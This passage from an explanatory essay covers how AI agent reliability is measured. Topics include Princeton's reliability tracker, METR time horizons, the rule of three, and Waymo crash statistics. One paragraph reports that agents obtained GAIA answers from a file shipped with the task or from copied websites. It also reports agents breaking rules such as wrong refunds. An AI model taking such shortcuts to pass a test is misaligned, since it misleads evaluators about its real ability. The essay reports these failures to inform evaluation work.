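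Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed names and formats in the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They then used a language model to check for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Outcomes still varied between runs because of rounding differences and changing server loads. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models ran at their default. This makes the comparison uneven, and if newer models ran with some randomness more often than older ones, the results could understate how much consistency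 has improved.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, describes two corrections they made after their first version. The original consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs ended the same way. A task with four successes in five now gets 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that came with the task or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and they blocked both routes. Removing test questions from a model's training data would not have prevented this, because the agents could find the answers during the test.

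### What improved and what did not

The dashboard's least and most accurate agents show where the progress has been.

| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
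| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

About four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability comes from the Brier score. The weaker agent's outcome consistency is nearly as high as the stronger one's, largely because the weaker agent fails so consistently. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, succeeds about half the time.

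The most consistent agent scored only 0.87. With five runs per task, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split 0.04, so this agent must have had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of the tasks. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an agent with unstable results. The imaginary erratic agent would average 0.23 over five runs, although its true score is 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but they did not test this explanation.

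Agents mostly coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, and the 15 agents' scores for it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent might recover from a failed database connection and handle "cancel my subscription", but fail on "end my plan". This can happen because many faults go away if the agent tries again. A rewording by another model may also drop an important detail, in which case part of the loss isn't the agent's fault. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

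Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stayed level or got worse on GAIA, which limits how much the better calibration helps users. The three most accurate agents, with success rates of 79% to 80%, had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81 (higher is better here). They would have scored slightly higher, about 0.83 or 0.84, if they had ignored the task and always stated their average success rate as their confidence.

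Newer models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the dashboard data match this description only loosely. Ten of the 15 agents had an average severity of at least 0.5, the value of a medium violation, so either almost all of these agents' violations were medium or a fair number were severe. The averages for the safest agents are based on very few violations.

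The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The size of this contrast depends on how it is measured. Between the two agents in the table, the success rate rises by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by only 0.16. But the failure rate falls by 76% and the shortfall from perfect reliability by about half, so reliability lags less than it appears to from the raw scores. The result is strongest for outcome consistency and discrimination, where the two agents hardly differ.

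Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a general claim, and the improvement on GAIA was much smaller than on τ-bench. Each benchmark used a single harness, and a different one might well change these agents' consistency, as it changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

### Would a more capable agent make these measures redundant?

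An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable is therefore enough only if they reach perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in quite different ways.

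Agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. If runs are independent, an agent with an 80% success rate has an 80% chance of succeeding in all of five runs when its failures all fall on the same tasks, but only a 33% chance when they are spread evenly across tasks. With a 99% success rate, the chance is between 95% and 99%. The objection is therefore roughly right about consistency for an agent that almost never fails, but wrong for one that fails a fifth of the time.

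Some agents on the dashboard had nearly equal success rates but differed on other measures. Two agents with success rates of 50.3% and 49.9% had outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. Two others, with success rates of 27.6% and 27.9%, had Brier scores of 0.59 and 0.46. Even perfect accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule out poor robustness, because an agent can solve every task as written and fail when a customer words it differently.

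Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. They also want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy. An assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but it could be unacceptable if it acts on its own and nobody can foresee its errors.

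### How errors add up over a long task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To complete the whole task correctly 90% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that corrects its mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. A small improvement in checking can therefore help more than a small improvement in the steps themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the research organisation METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation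 to mistakes.

An agent can recover from a mistake only if the mistake can be undone. A programmer's agent can edit a faulty line, but a customer-service agent can't easily recall a payment. METR's test tasks mostly let agents recover. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own caveat that very few of them are "punishing". Success rates on those tasks may therefore overstate how well agents would do when a single wrong action can't be undone.

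The simple multiplication also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but its success rate on 100-step tasks is 57%, because the mistakes are concentrated in tasks it would probably fail anyway. The same correlation makes retrying less useful, since an agent that misunderstands a company's refund policy will misunderstand it again on the next attempt.

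### METR's time horizons

METR measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long a model works on its own.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR gives an agent over a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs of each. Contractors with about five years' experience have usually done the same tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeeded. It then fits a curve in which

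log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

A system's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, compared with even odds at the 50% horizon. Reaching those odds requires halving the task's length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The original study, Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found that ratio.

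A 50% time horizon does not show how consistent an agent is, because the agent could always solve half of the tasks of that length or solve each of them half the time. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, falls between these extremes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task at least once in five runs would be about 66%, and its chance of solving it all five times would be about 34%.

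### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

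If T is the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). Setting this to 80% gives

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the constant-rate prediction, given the noise. A constant failure rate would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes, since each step would be as likely to cause failure as the one before.

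People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord calculates that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% for 12 hours, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when his own rule requires squaring it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he thought. Part of the gap may be because METR combined people of different ability, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

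In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents as well, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* another analyst's finding that the failure rate falls as a task goes on for every model examined. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the exponential curve. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over the task if k is below 1. Most models had a k of about 0.6, and people had 0.37. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.32^(1/k), or 0.15 when k is 0.6.

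A falling failure rate does not necessarily mean that an agent works more carefully as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, which are easier for it. Its failure rate is constant within each group. Across all tasks, however, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Long successful runs come mostly from the easier group, so the overall failure rate appears to fall.

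### Why was Claude Opus 4.5's ratio so low?

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of 0.09. (AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds the longer horizon to 4 hours and 50 minutes.) The table shows each curve's prediction from the 50% horizon alone.

| | 80% horizon | Ratio to 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
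|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 0.32 | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve with β = 0.6 | 58 minutes | 0.20 | 86 seconds |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 0.15 | 15 seconds |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 0.09 | none published |

All three curves predict a longer 80% horizon than METR estimated. Matching the estimate would take a k of about 0.48, which is closer to the human value than the usual 0.6 is. Ord had expected a value like this because Opus 4.5 has a good 50% horizon but a mediocre 80% horizon. But when the analyst fitted the Weibull curve to Opus 4.5's results, k was about the same as for other models. Ord says he is puzzled and suspects noise.

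Another possibility is that Opus 4.5 failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing skill or a fault in the task. If this happened on 16% of tasks of every length, and the failure rate was otherwise constant, the ratio would be 0.09. Such failures hardly matter for the 50% horizon but account for most of the 20% of failures that the 80% horizon allows. The 16% figure is only an illustration, since many other combinations would give the same ratio. One could check this explanation on very short tasks, where a constant failure rate alone would produce almost no failures.

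In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake in the fitting. The 27 minutes and the ratio of 0.09 are therefore better treated as early estimates for one model than as a general rule for how success falls off.

Newer models have made the horizons harder to measure, because they solve some of the longest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When the 50% horizon is that uncertain, we can learn very little from its ratio to the 80% horizon. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

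METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement. If that doubling rate is right and the 80% horizon were typically 0.09 times the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did.

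AI systems may do less well on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by the commentator Ramez Naam, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. The comparison is hard to interpret because real tasks differ from METR's in content and marking as well as in length. Still, it is a reason not to treat an 80% horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over with an 80% chance of success.

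Many uses need a success rate far above 80%, where the evidence is weakest. The curves in the table fit the existing data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons for the same model range from 15 seconds to 4 minutes. Ord gives a larger gap for the fitted curves, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

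## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

An agent that succeeds in all 100 test tasks may still fail once in every 50 tasks in use. The number of tests needed to support a developer's reliability claim depends on the failure rate claimed, and a tester can calculate it before starting if the claim is specific enough to test.

### What a reliability claim contains

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a reliability claim to include a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. "Our refund agent is 99.9% reliable" has none of these. An airline could test this claim instead: "On refund requests in English, with the current model and booking system, the agent pays a wrong amount or skips an identity check at most once in 1,000 requests. It made neither error in a test on 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's."

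The measured failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the customer gets the right refund. They count a case as a success if the agent notices that it cannot justify an answer and passes the case to a person. Suppose an airline's agent handles 940 of 1,000 requests correctly, refers 50 to staff and gets 10 wrong. Its failure rate is 1% on their definition, but 6% if the airline counts referrals as failures. An agent that referred every request would never fail on their definition, so a useful reliability claim also limits referrals.

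A reliability claim needs evidence of how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. Ten wrong refunds in 1,000 requests are a much worse record than ten in a million. Pan and colleagues use public collections of AI incidents to study the causes of failure but not to estimate failure rates, because nobody recorded how much the systems were used.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

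(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A hundred failure-free trials give an upper bound of about 3%. To claim at most one failure in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim then takes about 4,700 trials. A system's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

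The trials must also resemble the system's actual use. If the agent always gets one refund rule wrong, and that rule applies to one request in 500, the agent fails on two requests in every 1,000. A tester who leaves out such requests can still run 3,000 trials without seeing a failure.

### Failure rates too low to test

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would, by the rule of three, take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand identical copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

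The requirement itself is reasonable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A large aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about testing by a different route, Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For someone who starts with no opinion, they show that after t₀ hours without a failure the chance of running for another t hours without one is

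t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of another 99,000 is 1%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

They then ask whether other evidence could fill the gap. One candidate is the developer's record. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Another candidate is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, in the hope that the versions rarely fail together. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A third is mathematical proof, but it applies to a formal description of the program and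 its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining all this evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini think the improvement falls far short of what a rate of one in a billion requires. Even if engineers built a system that met the target, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

Some engineers object to attaching probabilities to design faults because people can easily deceive themselves with the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that anyone arguing about which engineering practices make accidents rarer is already arguing about probabilities. They add that the reliability engineers can demonstrate for software depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They therefore reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software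 can be shown to fail less than once in about 10,000 demands.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate mechanisms. The same approach suits AI agents. An airline can test a claim that its agent issues no more than one wrong refund in 1,000 requests, and can require a person to approve any refund large enough to make that rate unacceptable.

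### More runs or more questions?

The 3,000 trials have to be independent, and running 100 tasks 30 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials. Suppose an agent always fails on 3% of the tasks it will meet in use and always succeeds on the rest. A random sample of 100 tasks has about a 5% chance of containing none of the tasks it fails, and then all 3,000 runs will succeed. Repeating the tasks therefore does not lower the bound on the share of tasks the agent fails, which stays at 3/100.

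The same issue affects accuracy scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that are often confused in benchmark reports. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its accuracy on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

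The difference lies in how uncertain each figure is. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of runs per question. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same question. If the questions are a random sample, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

generalised accuracy: √(B / n + W / nk)

More runs shrink only the terms that contain k. Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 questions because it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. Then W is 0 and B is 0.25, so however many runs we do, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The table compares this model with one that solves every question half the time.

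| Standard error, in percentage points | Half always solved, half never | Each solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions, one run | 0 | 5 |
| These 100 questions, ten runs | 0 | 1.6 |
| All such questions, one run | 5 | 5 |
| All such questions, ten runs | 5 | 1.6 |

If a tester treated the first model's ten runs as 1,000 independent answers, they would report an uncertainty of 1.6 points instead of 5. So one model can clearly outperform another on a benchmark's questions even when there is only weak evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

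Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. It also estimates how much of the variation in results comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. The method was fitted to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averaging but often had narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions than averaging does, although testers can check some of them against the data.

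Separating the variation between runs from the variation between puzzles helps a tester decide whether to repeat runs or add puzzles. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, a set of models averaged about 83% on two kinds of puzzle, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table puzzles varied less from run to run than results on the logic puzzles, but more from puzzle to puzzle. A tester would therefore gain more from adding new puzzles for the table task, while repeat runs would be relatively more useful for the logic task.

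Neither kind of accuracy measures performance on tasks unlike those in the benchmark. The population of "all questions of this kind" is also hypothetical, since nobody drew the benchmark's questions at random from a list of all such questions.

### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars have a much clearer population of trials, the miles they drive. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles they would need to drive for a comparison with human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this.

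That is the easiest version of the question because it assumes a perfect record. The table shows how many miles are needed for harder versions and for more common events.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
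| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not let developers show before release that their cars cause fewer deaths. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

In a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's answer to the suspicion that the RAND researchers picked numbers for their calculation to suit a conclusion they had already reached. Strigini did not know whether they had, but he considered the conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is mileage without accidents. He said the conclusion's main assumption is that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

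### The record so far

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs enough driverless taxis to make some of these comparisons possible. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of 275 million, Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the latest quarter at 50 million miles, so the cars probably passed 275 million in July.

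This does not show whether Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even one death among the Waymo miles would leave the comparison inconclusive. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years in all, although a growing fleet would shorten that.

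The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With a count as low as 3, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 85% and 99%, though even 85% is a large reduction.

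Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study is only partly independent, because the mileage figures come from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

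### Choosing the human drivers

All these reductions depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo takes police reports and mileage from the areas where it operates and, according to its description of its method, includes only surface streets, which leaves out motorways. The choice of area matters because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5.2, the human average for that mix of streets. If the fleet has 2.6 crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% below 2.8 but 50% below 5.2.

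Human drivers and Waymo also report crashes differently. People often don't call the police about a minor injury, whereas Waymo must report any contact to the federal government. According to Clubic, Waymo allows for this by applying a 32% correction to the human injury figure. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%, rather than 82%.

The IIHS researchers instead adjusted the driverless crash figures. They read 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The 22% figure is a matter of judgement, but Waymo's crash rate would match the human one only if roughly 70% of the reports should have counted.

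Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) lists several objections, including that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not on Waymo's share of the country's driving.

A better objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Whether this matters depends on the claim. A city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary trips with Waymo trips would reduce injuries should use the average driver in an average car. Showing that the software drives better than a careful person would require comparing it with careful people in new cars that brake automatically,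 which these studies don't do.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that dashboards showing totals can serve as publicity and play down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. The totals are still good evidence about injuries overall, but not about any one kind of situation.

### New cities and missed situations

Waymo operates in about 15 US cities, but its safety analysis covers five areas. In the IIHS study, its cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and only 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the cars there may well have been safer than human drivers, but the overall reduction of 68% could not be assumed to hold in each city.

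Developers have to gather evidence again in a new city unless there is reason to think it resembles the old ones. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by the end of June. At Waymo's average human benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 33 crashes with injuries over that distance, which is enough to detect a large difference. For deaths, even if there had been none, the upper bound on the rate would be 35 per 100 million miles, about 32 times the national human rate. The belief that the cars cause few deaths in Atlanta therefore rests mainly on experience elsewhere.

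Some faults appear only when cars meet a situation that earlier testing missed. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after a car hit a telephone pole in Phoenix, and again in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. A car can pass many stopped buses before it hits a child, so crash rates are a poor way to find faults like the one with school buses.

A test programme can easily miss rare situations. If a situation arises on average once in 10 million miles, there is a 37% chance that it will not arise in 10 million miles of testing. If testing misses it, the company learns about it from passengers or the public.

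### Ways to need fewer tests

Testers can reduce the number of trials by using other information, but each method adds an assumption.

**Accelerated testing** concentrates on conditions in which failures should be common. Suppose a car drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain, and fails once per 100,000 miles in heavy rain and once per 10 million miles in other conditions. In ordinary driving, it fails about once per 5 million miles. Testers who drive only in heavy rain will see failures about 50 times as often. They can multiply that failure rate by 1% to estimate how often rain failures occur in ordinary driving, but this leaves out the other half of failures, which happen in other conditions. The method works if testers know which conditions cause the failures and how common those conditions are.

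Pan and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways to accelerate testing. One is to run more tasks in less time, which assumes that the passage of time does not affect the results. A refund agent that handles a year's requests in one day has not been tested on next year's fares. The other is to give the system corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs. This shows how performance declines, but testers can use the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only if they know how often such inputs occur.

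Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress testing can work for software as it does for bridges. Engineers can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic and infer that it is safe under normal traffic. Software usually fails on a particular combination of events that isn't obvious, so there may be no single stress to increase.

Simulation makes it practical to run huge numbers of trials. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computing has eased the statistical limit, but the doubt is now about the simulator and the program that decides whether each outcome was correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation, a billion simulated miles without a failure do not reduce that chance.

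A system's reliability can't always be calculated by simulating each part separately and multiplying the results, because an error in one part can trigger errors in others. In one simulation that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into a car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. A statistical model that allowed for such knock-on errors fitted the results better than one that treated the parts as independent, so multiplying separate reliabilities would have given the wrong answer for the whole system.

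**Prior evidence**, such as the record of an earlier and similar system, can count as trials already done. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a prior belief is worth b hours of clean running, and the chance of another t hours without a failure becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Suppose an engineer believes a new system resembles an old one, and this gives them as much confidence in it as a million hours of failure-free operation would. If the new system then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the time it has an even chance of surviving rises from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000. Nearly all the engineer's confidence still comes from the belief that the two systems are alike, which the test barely checks.

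**Reliability growth** models estimate reliability from the trend in failures as developers fix faults. Pan and colleagues applied one to California's records of disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode. The model's uncertainty intervals allow for the number of disengagements varying more from month to month than chance alone would produce.

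| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly lowered their disengagement rates. Waymo may have done so too, but its record is also compatible with no change. The measure has weaknesses, because a disengagement is not a crash, and a company can lower its rate by driving easier routes. Extrapolating the trend assumes that the routes stay similar and that fixes keep working as well as they did.

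Testing and fixing faults usually improves reliability less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 71 times that long. If a car mishandles 1,000 kinds of situation, each of which arises once in a billion miles, together they cause a failure every million miles, and fixing one lengthens the average gap by only about 1,000 miles.

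### What a software update does to earlier evidence

The rule of three applies only to a system that stays unchanged. An update may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where another fix is as likely to make reliability worse as better.

The old evidence still has some value if testers can say what the update might have changed. Suppose the refund agent failed once in 1,000 requests before an update. Its developers think there is a 90% chance that the update made no difference and a 10% chance that it raised the rate to one in 100. The expected failure rate nearly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.19%. After 300 trials of the new version without a failure, the chance that the update raised the rate falls to about 0.7%, and the expected rate falls to about 0.11%.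 The developers can therefore check for a large harm without repeating all the earlier trials. If the update might instead have raised the rate to two in 1,000, they would learn very little from 300 trials.

This reasoning is easier for ordinary software, where an engineer can often point to the lines that changed and the functions that use them. Retraining a neural network can change all its internal values at once. The new model may match the old one's test score and still fail on inputs the old one handled correctly, as with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers.

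Pan and colleagues apply the same caution to agents, advising developers to record each change to prompts, tools or rules and retest whatever it affects. If a system changes itself, they would treat the result as a new version, test it independently, and compare failures before and after the change.

Frequent updates leave little time to test each version in use. If a company with Waymo's mileage updated its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Average human drivers would have about 63 crashes with injuries over that distance, so the company could tell within the month if its cars had become as dangerous as those drivers. But it would expect only about 11 from its own cars, and about 13 from a version that was 20% worse. The company could not distinguish that increase from chance before the next version came out.

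## How does accuracy change over a system's lifetime?

A model's accuracy can change even if its parameters stay the same. At the imaginary hospital, a new virus may alter how patients deteriorate, or the laboratory may buy new analysers. Nurses may act on the alerts and so prevent the outcomes that the hospital uses to score the model. The seller may also replace the model or the software that runs it. The hospital needs to find the cause of a fall in accuracy as well as measure it, because the right response depends on the cause.

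### Where the change comes from

A well-known model that estimated flu cases from internet searches became less accurate as the world changed. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) notes that the model did remarkably well in 2008 but estimated twice the true number of cases in 2013. The number of searches per case had evidently risen.

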